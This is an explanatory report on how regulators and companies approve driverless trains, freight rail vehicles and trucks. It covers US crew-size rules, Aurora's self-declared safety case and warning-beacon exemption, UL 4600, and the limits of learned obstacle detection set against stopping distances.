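The Glasgow Subway's new trains began carrying passengers in December 2023 with drivers aboard. In July 2024 the Office of Rail and Road described a programme of new signalling, a new control centre and platform barriers that "aims to provide" the capability for unattended running. A railway with that capability can still choose to keep attendants on its trains, as London's Docklands Light Railway does.

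### The American crew rule and the Georgia pilot

In the United States, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, a 2024 rule from the national rail safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), requires at least two crew members on a train, except in certain one-person operations that the FRA considers low-risk. The rule sets a default for staffing, whereas Australian accreditation starts from the particular railway and its ability to manage the risk. A US freight railway that wanted to run driverless trains like AutoHaul's would need some form of exemption from the crew rule as well as a good safety case.

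The railways challenged the rule in court, arguing that the FRA had failed to justify it properly after earlier finding that no such rule was needed (Chiem, 2026, *Railroads, Feds Spar Over Train Crew Size Rule In 11th Circ*). On 11 August 2026 a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule and found the safety reasons adequate (Chiem, 2026, *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*). By 25 September the railways had asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

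They have also asked the Trump administration to repeal the rule, according to FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*. Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025) covers a bill in Congress that would do the same. A single railway can also ask for an exception. First Coast Railroad petitioned to run trains with one person, and the FRA invited public comments until May 2026, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

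The Federal Railroad Administration has nonetheless approved tests of freight vehicles that have no crew cab. The vehicles, made by Parallel Systems, a Los Angeles company, run on batteries and work in pairs, with each pair carrying one shipping container. Several pairs can travel together as a platoon without being coupled. The agency's *Program Approval* (2025) allows tests on up to 160 miles of two short railways in Georgia, both owned by Genesee & Wyoming.

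The programme has seven phases. The first two test the controls and brakes, then run the vehicles over longer distances. The third and fourth introduce remote operation, at first under direct supervision. The fifth tests an upgraded vehicle, the sixth mixes the vehicles with ordinary trains, and the seventh sends platoons over the whole route. After each phase, the railways, Parallel Systems and the FRA review the results together, and the next phase can't begin without the FRA's written approval.

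The FRA attached 23 conditions. The most important ones for safety are these:

- The tests must stay on the stated stretch of track, which has no signals and where a dispatcher gives each train permission to occupy a section.
- A person must guard every level crossing during every phase.
- Each control device must have an emergency stop, and each vehicle must have a switch that people can reach safely.
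- The railways must set in advance how long a vehicle may be out of contact before it brakes automatically.
- There must be a safe way to move a failed vehicle, and local emergency crews must receive training.
- Before the third phase, the FRA must approve updated safety plans covering the railway and its equipment.

The FRA suspended many of its ordinary rules for the tests, mostly because they concern parts that the vehicles lack, such as cabs and couplers. The suspended rules include some on certifying drivers and conductors, but not the crew-size rule. The FRA may have left that rule in place because, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, it doesn't apply to trains under a remote-control operator. The FRA doesn't address this in its notice.

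The vehicles also have to activate the warnings at crossings. Most American crossing warnings start when a train's wheels and axles connect the two rails electrically, so the lights may stay off if an approaching vehicle doesn't make that connection reliably. The FRA therefore required a successful check of this before the railways could move on from the second phase, and they have to repeat it in later phases.

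In the first phase a vehicle covered 90 miles on a two-mile section of track and passed "all safety milestones", according to the company's account in Worrell's *Parallel Systems First Commercial Pilot*. By September 2025 the second phase had begun, on 30 miles of track with 43 crossings. A year later the company was testing on about 48 km (30 miles) of track between Vidalia and the area east of Helena, according to Chip.pl's *Kolej bez lokomotyw?* (2026). This suggests that the tests had not yet reached the full 160 miles. In October 2026 the company raised $100 million and described its progress as "live commercial deployment under regulatory test approval" in material it supplied for the Los Angeles Times' *Parallel Systems Raises $100M Series C to Commercialize Its Autonomous Freight Rail* (2026). That deployment depends on the test approval, which the FRA can still change or withdraw.

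TTD (2024), a federation of transport unions, wanted the FRA to impose the stricter conditions the federation proposed or reject the tests. Of 154 public comments, 122 raised concerns, according to FreightWaves' *FRA approves first autonomous railcar test program*. The FRA replied that many of these comments would matter only if a railway applied to use the vehicles on the general network. That is fair for a test with a guard at every crossing, but the FRA has yet to address the hardest questions.

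### From a private railway to a shared line

AutoHaul's accreditation has some relevance to shared lines, because it shows that a regulator can accept unattended freight trains without the closed track of a metro. Rio Tinto's trains cross public roads on track that has no continuous fence. Another railway could also adopt the same method by installing the new protection while drivers are still aboard, letting the system drive under supervision, and removing people only where the safety case is strongest.

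The result transfers much less well to Parallel Systems' 30-mile test section in Georgia. Rio Tinto has roughly one crossing for every 16 km of track, even counting its private crossings, while the test section has one about every 1.1 km, or 14 times as many. AutoHaul stops trains by shortening a movement authority in its signalling system. The Georgia line has no signals, so a railway there would have to build another link between a crossing and the train, then show that it worked.

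Another difference is that Rio Tinto runs the tracks, trains, timetable and maintenance, so ONRSR could ask one company whether it had effective control. On a shared line, one company may own the track while several others run trains. The crash at Urda involved trains from two operators and a control centre directing them after the normal protection failed. AutoHaul's approval offers little evidence about how an unattended freight train would cope in that situation, or how much harm it would do if it hit a passenger train.

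The risk also remains when one company is in charge. Safe to Work's *What are the safety values of autonomous mining vehicles* reports three AutoHaul derailments in the first few years. Australian Mining Review's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry* describes five workers evacuating a broken-down train in May 2024 before an automated train reached it.

AutoHaul would therefore be a poor reference system, in the European sense, for a busy shared line as a whole. It could still be useful evidence for individual parts, such as crossing scanners linked to signalling. The Dutch trial between Hengelo and Enschede ran in conditions closer to those of such a line, but it kept a safety driver aboard.

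The law doesn't always follow these differences in risk. In Cedarville, Michigan, six-car automated trains carry limestone from a mine to a port over a private line with level crossings. According to FreightWaves' *Shippers told autonomous technology could lure freight from trucks to rail* (2026), the FRA doesn't regulate the line because it has no connection to the national rail network, though the company follows industry standards for lights and horns anyway. A connected railway would need the FRA's permission to run the same trains, even though motorists at its crossings would face much the same danger.

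## Driverless trucks and self-declared safety

A company that wants to run driverless trucks in Texas relies on self-declaration. It writes the safety case, decides when the case is complete and starts the service, without having to persuade a regulator like ONRSR that it can manage the risks. An authority can still restrict a permit, order a recall or withdraw permission afterwards.

Under American law, manufacturers of ordinary trucks already certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test the vehicles later and order a recall. This works fairly well for brakes, because the federal standard sets a stopping distance that anyone with a test track can measure. No federal standard sets an equivalent test for driving software, so the developer chooses the safety criteria and decides whether its truck meets them.

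### Inside Aurora's safety case

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), which came out shortly before the company launched its driverless service, describes how it decides that a truck is ready. NHTSA encourages developers to publish such reports but doesn't require them. The top claim is that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five branches support it:

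- **Proficiency:** The truck drives safely when everything is working. The evidence comes from hazard analysis and tests within the operational design domain, which at launch excluded sustained winds above 25 mph.
- **Failing safely:** The truck detects its own faults and reaches a minimal risk condition. It has backups for steering, braking, power, communication and computing.
- **Continuous improvement:** Aurora tracks warning signs, such as a rise in hard braking, and investigates them before they lead to a crash.
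- **Resilience:** The truck can withstand cyberattacks and misuse, and the company has a plan for responding to crashes.
- **Trustworthiness:** The company manages safety properly. Employees can report concerns without punishment, for example, and can ask for the fleet to stop running.

Aurora breaks these claims down into requirements that engineers can test. If the truck passes, they add the result as evidence and close the claim. If it fails, Aurora can fix the problem, reduce the risk or accept it. A closed safety case may therefore include failed requirements that senior managers have accepted.

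Aurora keeps a separate safety case for each kind of operation. While a person supervises from behind the wheel, the safety case includes claims about that person's training and ability to take control. Once the person leaves, Aurora drops those claims and has to support its overall safety claim without them.

Proficiency is the hardest branch to complete, because engineers have to deal with situations they haven't thought of. Aurora sorts situations by whether its developers know about them and whether the truck can handle them. Ice is known and unsafe, so Aurora doesn't send trucks out on icy roads. Its hypothetical example of an unknown danger is a truck carrying wind turbine blades, which developers might never have considered. Aurora's own system has met such loads and can respond to them. Brainstorming, simulation and road tests can uncover more unknown dangers, but nobody can know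 how many remain.

Aurora also studied fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas-Houston route between 2018 and 2022. It simulated the 29 in which its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and concluded that the system would have prevented all of them. This is relevant evidence about human mistakes, but the sample contains only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, so it can't show crashes that the software would cause and a human would not.

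A Safety Review Board of senior leaders decides whether to launch. It examines the safety case, test results, operating procedures and outstanding risks, and can ask for more work. The release process also considers business and legal risks. The chief executive is ultimately responsible for safety, so it is clear who is accountable for a bad decision.

Aurora did bring in outsiders, but gave them narrower roles. In 2024 it commissioned TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, to carry out a two-month audit of its safety management. The findings were favourable, but a company can manage safety well and still misjudge whether its truck is safe. Aurora also meets monthly with an advisory board whose members include former heads of NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, but the Safety Review Board makes the final decision.

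### What an outsider can check

Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that the testing behind the safety case covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. The totals show a lot of effort, but not how hard the tests were or how many the truck failed.

The tests also overlap, because Aurora takes a situation from the road and creates many variations of it in simulation. A thousand variations on the same lane change provide much less information than a thousand unrelated situations. The rule of three would put the truck's failure rate below about one in 900,000 only if all 2.7 million tests were independent samples of real driving and the truck passed every one.

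| Part of the safety case | What outsiders can see | What stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Aurora's general framework, which it publishes online | The full safety case for a particular route |
| Operating conditions | Routes, speeds and wind limits | The test results behind those limits |
| Tests | Kinds of test and overall totals | Pass marks, failures and accepted risks |
| Safety management | The auditors' conclusion | The documents and interviews behind it |
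| Operation | Crash reports to regulators | Most internal warning signs |

Outsiders can therefore judge whether Aurora is asking sensible questions. They mostly can't judge its answers.

### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It requires a safety case that covers the product's whole life, including maintenance and software updates, and its effects on people who never ride in it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. For instance, a truck developer would have to consider how other drivers will know that its truck has broken down.

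The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a road test, but it calls for the developer to keep checking the safety case after launch. For example, if the developer assumed in the safety case that a truck would stop on a highway shoulder no more than once in 50,000 miles, it should count the stops and, if they are more frequent, revisit every claim that relied on that figure.

UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessor, who checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The assessor can work for the same company if they are sufficiently independent of the people who built the system. Aurora lists UL 4600 among the standards applicable to self-driving technology, but it doesn't claim in its report that an independent assessor has checked its safety case. Conforming to the standard wouldn't make the evidence public.

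### The launch and the reversal

Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston on 27 April 2025. According to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*, an observer rode in the back of the cab when the company expected bad weather. If the truck pulled over because of the weather, the observer could switch it to manual and finish the trip. Only some of the driverless trips were therefore unattended.

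On 16 May, less than three weeks after the launch, Urmson announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat. PACCAR, which makes Aurora's Peterbilt trucks, had asked for this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Urmson didn't identify the parts. He maintained that the truck was safe without anyone in the seat and that the observer would not operate it. By then the trucks had driven more than 6,000 driverless miles.

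There had been signs of disagreement. Axios noted that the Peterbilt logo was missing or covered in Aurora's launch photographs. Two days before the announcement, Bleecker Street Research suggested that Aurora and PACCAR disagreed about the timing of the launch. Bleecker is a short-seller, so it profits when a company's shares fall, but the request made its suggestion more credible. PACCAR declined to comment.

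The observer's purpose is unclear, because neither company has published enough to establish it. If PACCAR feared that a part might fail in a way the software couldn't handle, a person in the seat would help only by being ready to take over, which Aurora said was not the observer's job. PACCAR might instead have wanted someone there to deal with breakdowns, or worried about being blamed for a crash.

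Aurora owned the trucks and had approved them for driverless operation itself, but it still needed PACCAR's goodwill because it planned eventually to have manufacturers sell trucks with its system to freight carriers, who would pay Aurora by the mile. Volvo, its other manufacturing partner at the time, told Axios it would remove the safety driver only after evaluating "all factors". The manufacturers had some of the power a regulator would have under accreditation, but they did not have to explain publicly how they used it.

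### How many trucks run with nobody aboard

Aurora's solution was to buy trucks from another manufacturer, International. In an October 2025 announcement, reproduced in Arizona Technology Council's *Aurora expands driverless trucking service* (2025), Aurora said it planned to close a safety case for these trucks and run them without a "partner-requested observer" in the second quarter of 2026.

Aurora's trucks still carried observers in February 2026, and removing them would let the trucks run with fewer stops. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, which takes more than 15 hours at the trucks' usual 65 mph. A human truck driver may generally drive for only 11 hours in a shift. In Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026), a roadside inspection specialist explains that driving limits don't apply to an observer who has no interaction with the vehicle.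 Aurora agreed, but said its observers still had to follow the rules for on-duty time and took breaks for food and rest.

The new trucks launched in July, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Roush, which fits them out, was aiming for a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. On an October call, Aurora's managers acknowledged that supply delays and quality checks on components had since slowed assembly, according to the summary in finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

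Public figures for Aurora's driverless fleet differ. The company's April 2026 request for a federal exemption put it at 109 trucks, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). That figure probably includes trucks with observers, because Aurora was still preparing to remove the observers. *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a December article on a German stock-market site, gives "more than 20" driverless trucks built or in the fleet. About 20 is therefore the better estimate of how many can run with nobody aboard, though some of those may not be in service yet.

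A few weeks before the exemption was granted in October, Aurora still expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, Land Line reports. It planned to add 20 a week from early December. At that rate, it would have only about 100 of the new trucks by the end of December, even if production went perfectly. Its target for 2030 is 30,000 trucks.

Kodiak, another developer, is writing and closing its own safety case. By late 2025 it had supplied Atlas Energy Solutions with 10 driverless trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, and was working on a separate safety case for long-haul freight. It has carried more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with an observer aboard. In autumn 2026 it said it was months away from running without one.

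### The warning triangles

Companies decided for themselves whether their trucks could drive safely, but they needed federal permission to depart from a comparatively minor rule on warning devices. If a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than ordinary traffic, the driver must set out warning devices within 10 minutes. The Federal Register (2024) lists the options as three reflective triangles, at least six fusees (roadside flares) or three liquid-burning flares. On an ordinary two-way road, one device goes about 10 feet from the truck and one goes about 100 feet away in each direction. On a divided highway, all three go on the side facing approaching traffic, with the farthest about 200 feet back.

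A car at 70 mph covers the 200 feet between the triangle and the truck in about two seconds. That extra warning matters most when the truck is just beyond a bend or the crest of a hill. Aurora wanted to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Nobody has to walk along the shoulder to set them up, but they are at the end of the truck farthest from drivers approaching from behind.

In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which was also developing automated trucks, asked the trucking regulator for a five-year exemption (FMCSA, 2023). The agency refused in December 2024, saying the request lacked "necessary monitoring controls to ensure highway safety". Aurora sued, and its trucks began running four months later without an exemption. If a truck broke down with nobody aboard, someone would have had to reach it within 10 minutes to comply with the rule.

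FMCSA then changed course and gave Aurora a temporary waiver in October 2025 (FMCSA, 2025), and Aurora dropped its lawsuit. Under the January terms, FMCSA also let other carriers use the waiver but kept operations mainly on Interstate highways (FMCSA, 2026). In April, it granted another waiver, until 9 July (FMCSA, 2026). Aurora meanwhile applied again for a five-year exemption. In its notice of the application, FMCSA (2026) said the legal test was whether the exemption would probably be at least as safe as the existing rule.

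More than 400 comments arrived. CDLLife reports that the Texas Trucking Association thought the beacons were at least as effective as the existing devices. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) argued that Aurora's research didn't prove this for curves, hills, bad weather, different trailers or equipment failures. It also pointed out that beacons could fail or be hard to see if the truck was on its side.

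The agency granted the exemption from 7 October 2026. It accepted that beacons might not work in some unusual cases, but answered that triangles can fall over and that an injured driver may never put them out. Land Line reports that the agency had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often. Comparing the failures of both devices is reasonable, but a lack of data doesn't show that they are equally safe. The agency had refused the first request for lack of monitoring, and has now added some. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, lists conditions that include switching on the beacons within five minutes, reporting crashes within five days and filing annual reports. Because the fleet has about 20 trucks, those reports may take years to show whether beacons work as well as triangles.

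A lawsuit over the earlier waivers continued. Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van in areas where Aurora operates, argued that the missing triangles put him at particular risk. The agency called the danger speculative. On 5 October, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the waiver. Giannoulias asked it to reconsider that day, offering internal material that he said came from an Aurora employee. Aurora asked the court to seal the material as proprietary.

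### Texas, California and the federal government

The exemption is the main federal change of 2026 for these trucks, but it covers only warning devices and lamps. Neither FMCSA nor NHTSA has to approve the driving system before a truck sets out, though NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect.

Texas didn't require an authorization when Aurora launched. It has enforced an authorization requirement since May 2026, but the authorization is based on the company's own statements about its vehicles, so Aurora's Safety Review Board still makes the most important safety decision.

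California has been much more restrictive. Its permits for automated vehicles traditionally excluded those weighing 10,001 pounds or more, which ruled out heavy freight trucks. In *Innovations in Transportation*, a state transportation commission memo dated 1 May 2026, Tiejiao (2026) expected the Department of Motor Vehicles to adopt rules covering heavy trucks that month. The draft the department published in 2025 would require developers to go through supervised and then driverless testing before commercial service, with 500,000 test miles for heavy trucks at each stage.

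That would let a public authority decide before launch, as ONRSR does. But 500,000 miles is only 1/400 of the 200 million miles needed under the rule of three for fatal truck crashes, so California officials would still have to rely mainly on evidence about the truck's design and tests.

### The dispute over self-declaration

Critics can object to self-declaration even if developers are honest, because people who have spent years building a truck tend to interpret doubtful results in its favour and may be under financial pressure to launch. Aurora lost $201 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Without access to the evidence, outsiders can't catch a mistake before the trucks are on the road. A small fleet might then run for years before a rare fault kills someone, and by then thousands of trucks could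 have the same fault, exposing other drivers to a risk they never agreed to take.

OOIDA's president, Todd Spencer, accuses the industry of fighting "tooth and nail against even minimal transparency and accountability". The lawsuit over the triangles gives some support to his complaint about transparency. Developers have legitimate trade secrets, but the public has to take on trust any part of a safety case that they keep secret.

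Developers can answer that official approval is only as reliable as the test behind it, and no one has a proven test for driving software. A regulator could check the paperwork, which might create false confidence, or invent a pass mark that favours today's technology over something safer. The developer understands the system best and has a lot to lose, since there is no driver to share the blame. Cruise, a robotaxi company, lost its California driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. If the trucks are safer than human drivers, delaying them would also mean more deaths. And a company can limit the harm from its mistakes by starting with a few trucks on one route in good weather, as Aurora did.

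This is a good argument against setting a fixed pass mark too early, but a much weaker one against independent review. ONRSR had no settled standard for driverless ore trains either, but its specialists still examined AutoHaul closely before approving it.

The threat of ruin should discourage a company from launching a truck it believes is dangerous, but it does much less to stop a company that mistakenly believes its truck is safe. An independent assessor could help catch such mistakes, and a state could require one without giving its own officials a veto over every launch. The assessor would need to see which requirements the truck failed and which risks the developer accepted. Because the developer would probably be paying for the work, the assessor would also need a contract that protects them if they reach an unwelcome conclusion.

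## Detecting people and obstacles where there is no fence

A regulator can approve a metro with platform doors even if its trains have no cameras, because the metro's safety case, like that of a fenced container yard, depends on keeping people out of the way.

Where people can get onto the track, the machine has to detect them early enough to stop. The detector may miss a person, or detect them too late for the machine to stop. A person may also step out so late that the machine couldn't stop in time even with a perfect detector.

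### Learned perception and the standards

Detectors that can tell a person from a signal post often use learned perception, which is image recognition trained on examples. Developers give a neural network thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, without writing a description of what a person looks like.

Railway and machinery standards call for a specification of what the software must do, so that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) describes the usual process for machinery under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Developers use prescribed methods to avoid systematic errors, and they calculate the probability of random component faults. This process is poorly suited to a neural network that misses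 a crouching person, because the cause may simply be too few crouching people in the training images.

Code coverage, a common measure of software testing, doesn't help much either. A conventional program follows different branches for different inputs, so testers can check that they have run every branch. But a neural network runs nearly the same calculations on every picture, so one photograph of an empty track could exercise almost all of the code without testing how the network responds to people.

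Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, report that railways use AI only for functions that aren't safety-critical. The researchers, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, argue that the 80–99% accuracy typical of these models falls far short of the failure rates that safety integrity levels require. They are probably right, but accuracy and failure rate measure different things. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a network with 99% accuracy would get 360 of them wrong. Most of those errors might be harmless because the next picture corrects them. The danger is that the network misses a person in every picture until it is too late to brake, and accuracy doesn't show how often that happens.

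One partial remedy is a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to a picture won't change the network's answer. For a picture x and a limit c, f(x) = f(x + δ) for every change δ smaller than c. This protects against a few altered pixels changing "person" to "clear". But the certificate doesn't show that the original answer was correct, and a wrong answer can be certified too.

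Researchers are also trying to turn vague worries about learned perception into requirements that an assessor can check. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies this approach to the camera software that finds the track for a driverless regional train. The developers have to produce evidence that they have dealt with inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic training images and a lack of robustness. The approach covers only the concerns that somebody has listed.

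The standards are changing slowly. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) finds no standardised certification route for deep learning on railways. In April 2026 CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, circulated a draft amendment to its railway software standard. The draft offers guidance on AI but adds no technical requirements. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the planned changes include acknowledging AI's potential in areas that aren't safety-critical. That would not give railways a route to approving an obstacle detector that uses machine learning.

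### Testing UL 4600 on a train

In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte (2022) asked whether UL 4600, the safety-case standard for autonomous products, could fill the gap. As a thought experiment, they designed a controller for unattended trains on open European lines and checked it against the standard's section on autonomy.

In this design, perception is the only safety-critical function that uses machine learning. A central program called the kernel makes every braking decision by fixed rules. If an obstacle is far away, the kernel slows the train to give the obstacle time to leave. If the obstacle stays, the kernel stops the train. If an obstacle is too close for the normal brakes, the kernel applies the emergency brakes.

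The safety analysis began with five hazards that follow from the driver's absence: a missed obstacle, a wrong position, passengers still at the doors, a missed restrictive signal and an undetected malfunction. It then covered where and in what conditions the train would run. Finally, it traced each hazard from the sensor to the brakes to check that the design reduced the risk at each stage.

| Function | Basis for certification | Conclusion |
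|---|---|---|
| Braking decisions, radio, position from trackside beacons | Existing European railway standards | Certifiable |
| Routine acceleration and braking | Existing standards at a lower integrity level if conventional, UL 4600 if learned | Certifiable, because the protection system supervises it |
| Detecting obstacles, reading signals, positioning by landmarks, watching passengers at doors | UL 4600 for the learned parts | Certifiable for freight and metro trains |
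| Monitoring the train's condition | None proposed | Set aside |
| Unattended high-speed passenger trains | None | Not feasible, because evidence on obstacle detection stops at 120 km/h |

They also saw the poorest prospects for trains that continually revise their own plans and negotiate their way across the network, because engineers can't fully specify that behaviour in advance.

Peleska and colleagues' positive conclusion does not cover condition monitoring, which they set aside because nobody knows how much a driver's experience contributes to safety, and so how good a replacement must be. But an undetected malfunction is one of their five hazards, so their case for certifying the train's control system leaves some of the driver's implicit work unresolved. They also assume that signalling keeps other trains away, so the detector only has to find unexpected objects. That assumption is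 weakest in degraded mode, as at Urda.

### Can several imperfect detectors make a good one?

The design uses two detection channels that work differently, for example a neural network and conventional image processing. If either reports an obstacle, the train treats it as real. In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculated whether this design would meet their target of at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour for a freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h.

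Suppose each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016. Assume that an obstacle or badly degraded image occurs twice a day. The rate of dangerous misses is then:

(2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

(The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own formula.) Either figure is hundreds of times too high. The proposed solution is to use three of these two-channel modules and let the train continue only if all three report a clear track:

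(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

That beats the target by a factor of almost 300, but only if the modules fail independently. If one in 1,000 of a module's misses were shared by the other two, shared misses alone would occur at 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which exceeds the target. All three modules could plausibly miss a person in dark clothing at dusk.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing independence by comparing which parts of each picture the channels relied on. The test is sensible, but ruling out such a small overlap would take very many difficult pictures. Requiring all three modules to agree also means a false alarm from any one stops the train.

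### The Dutch trial

The trial between Hengelo and Enschede used learned obstacle detection on a passenger train in ordinary traffic. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 49 runs took place in daylight between June and September 2025, with a safety driver aboard, mostly in dry weather with occasional light to moderate rain.

The network recognised four kinds of object: people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops. It had no category for animals or fallen trees. The team trained it on 8,835 pictures and checked it on another 600, all from the trial train. The train was supposed to stop for anything on the track or within half a metre of it, and slow down for anything within 1.5 metres.

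In stationary tests, the stereo cameras consistently detected a person at up to 50 metres, and another train or a buffer stop at up to 70. A second set of sensors, including a long-range camera and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), added 20 metres to each range. The team used only the stereo cameras in the moving tests because it wanted a simpler, more reliable system.

The moving tests with a deliberate obstacle used a mannequin in a reflective vest, on a shunting track at 20 km/h. The team made at least 10 such runs and reported no missed obstacles. With ten detections in ten runs, the miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. That bound applies only to a mannequin in a reflective vest in good light.

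Early problems connecting the detector to the rest of the system forced the safety driver to intervene as the train approached obstacles, but this stopped once the system had stabilised. The driver also had to move the train when it lost its position or failed to resume after a station stop. People standing behind the platform safety line and trains on neighbouring tracks in curves caused false alarms. In the 600 check pictures, the network missed some obstacles that were distant or in crowds. The team left night running and deliberate equipment failures out of the trial.

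On the open line, the train ran too fast to stop within the distance at which its cameras could reliably detect a person. Braakman and colleagues give its top speed as 125 km/h in some places and 80 km/h in another. Even at 80 km/h it needed 247 metres to stop, about five times that distance. They calculate that the detector could support speeds up to about 34 km/h. The faster runs showed that the automated driving functions worked together, but protection from unexpected obstacles still depended on the safety driver and on people staying off the track.

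### Stopping distance against detection range

The same comparison works for other machines. A machine travelling at speed v, with a delay t before its brakes take hold and a steady braking rate a, needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/2a

The table assumes loaded vehicles on dry, level ground. The freight train brakes at 0.25 m/s² after a 5-second delay, the truck at 4 m/s² after 1 second and the yard carrier at 1 m/s² after 1 second. These values are illustrative, and a real safety case would need measured ones. The last column uses the Dutch trial's 50-metre range for detecting people.

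| Machine | Stopping distance at lower speed | Stopping distance at higher speed | Fastest speed that allows a stop within 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight train | 90 m at 20 km/h | 853 m at 70 km/h | 14 km/h |
| Truck | 17 m at 30 km/h | 135 m at 105 km/h | 59 km/h |
| Yard carrier | 7 m at 10 km/h | 31 m at 25 km/h | 33 km/h |

The carrier can stop in time at both speeds, but the truck only at the lower one. Longer-range sensors could cover the 135 metres the truck needs to stop from the higher speed on a straight, dry road. If a wet road halved its braking rate, it would need about 240 metres, and a hill would block the view of any sensor on the truck. The freight train can't stop in time at either speed, and at 70 km/h its detector would need 17 times the range.

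A long detection range isn't enough if people can appear suddenly. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a stack 10 metres ahead of the carrier. At 25 km/h, the carrier travels 7 metres before its brakes begin to slow it, and it hits the worker at about 23 km/h. It could stop within 10 metres only if it were travelling at 13 km/h or less.

The more often a detector encounters people or obstacles, the more reliable it must also be. Under the freight train's target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, with two obstacles a day, it could miss only about one in 830,000. By the rule of three, showing this through trials alone would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a miss. Even an imperfect fence can make a detector much easier to approve. If the fence cut the number of obstacles to two a year, the detector could miss one in about 2,300, and about 7,000 independent encounters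 without a miss would be enough to show this.

Detection can replace a fence for a slow carrier in an open yard if its miss rate is low enough. It can't replace one for a loaded freight train at normal speed, or wherever people can step into a vehicle's path within its stopping distance.

### Lower speed, stop sensors and site sensors

The simplest compromise is to run trains more slowly. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h on the rest of their route. The 8 km journey would then take at least 16 minutes, compared with 9 to 13 minutes in the trial. That might be acceptable for moving empty trains, but few freight railways could run long journeys at the 14 km/h in the table.

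An **independent stop sensor** is a simple device, separate from the driving software, that can only stop the machine. For example, a laser scanner might apply the brakes whenever it detects anything within 10 metres, without identifying the object. The driving software can't overrule it. Engineers can specify exactly what the sensor must do and test it under ordinary standards, so the safety case depends less on the learned driving software.

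The scanner will stop for a plastic bag as readily as for a person, and its short range limits speed. With a 10-metre range, the carrier could travel at 13 km/h, but the freight train at less than 5 km/h. The Dutch team tried a LiDAR method without learned software in stationary tests and thought it had potential as an alternative.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) tested a runtime checker that checked a neural network's output in simulations of signal detection. A checker may catch a signal that the network has misread, but if it only examines the network's output, it can't catch a person the network has missed. A stop sensor can detect that person because it makes its own measurement.

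**Site sensors** are fixed to the ground or a structure and monitor one place, as Rio Tinto's scanners do at level crossings. They can also cover a blind corner, but they need a reliable way to stop the machine. The Dutch route has three level crossings that signals don't protect, so a sensor there couldn't stop a train by holding a signal at red. Covering a whole railway this way would be expensive, but a port could put sensors at the few corners where workers step into a carrier's path and slow the carriers until each corner is clear.

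## Stopping, recovery and manual override

The usual response to a danger, whatever detects it, is to stop. A stopped machine is not necessarily safe, though the term "minimal risk condition" encourages people to think it is. As Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, SAE's definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk doesn't have to be minimal. The definition also doesn't cover other dangers, such as smoke in a tunnel or a person trapped under the wheels.

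### When a stop is not safe

If a metro train catches fire in a tunnel, stopping immediately could leave passengers in the smoke, while continuing to a station would give them a way out. The Office of Rail and Road therefore doesn't always want unattended trains to stop at once. When a passenger raises an alarm between stations, controllers direct the train to the next suitable point where emergency services can reach it. If the train reports a safety-critical fault, controllers may stop it immediately or take it out of service at the next opportunity. A train that cannot continue even in a degraded mode needs an evacuation plan at least as effective as having staff aboard.

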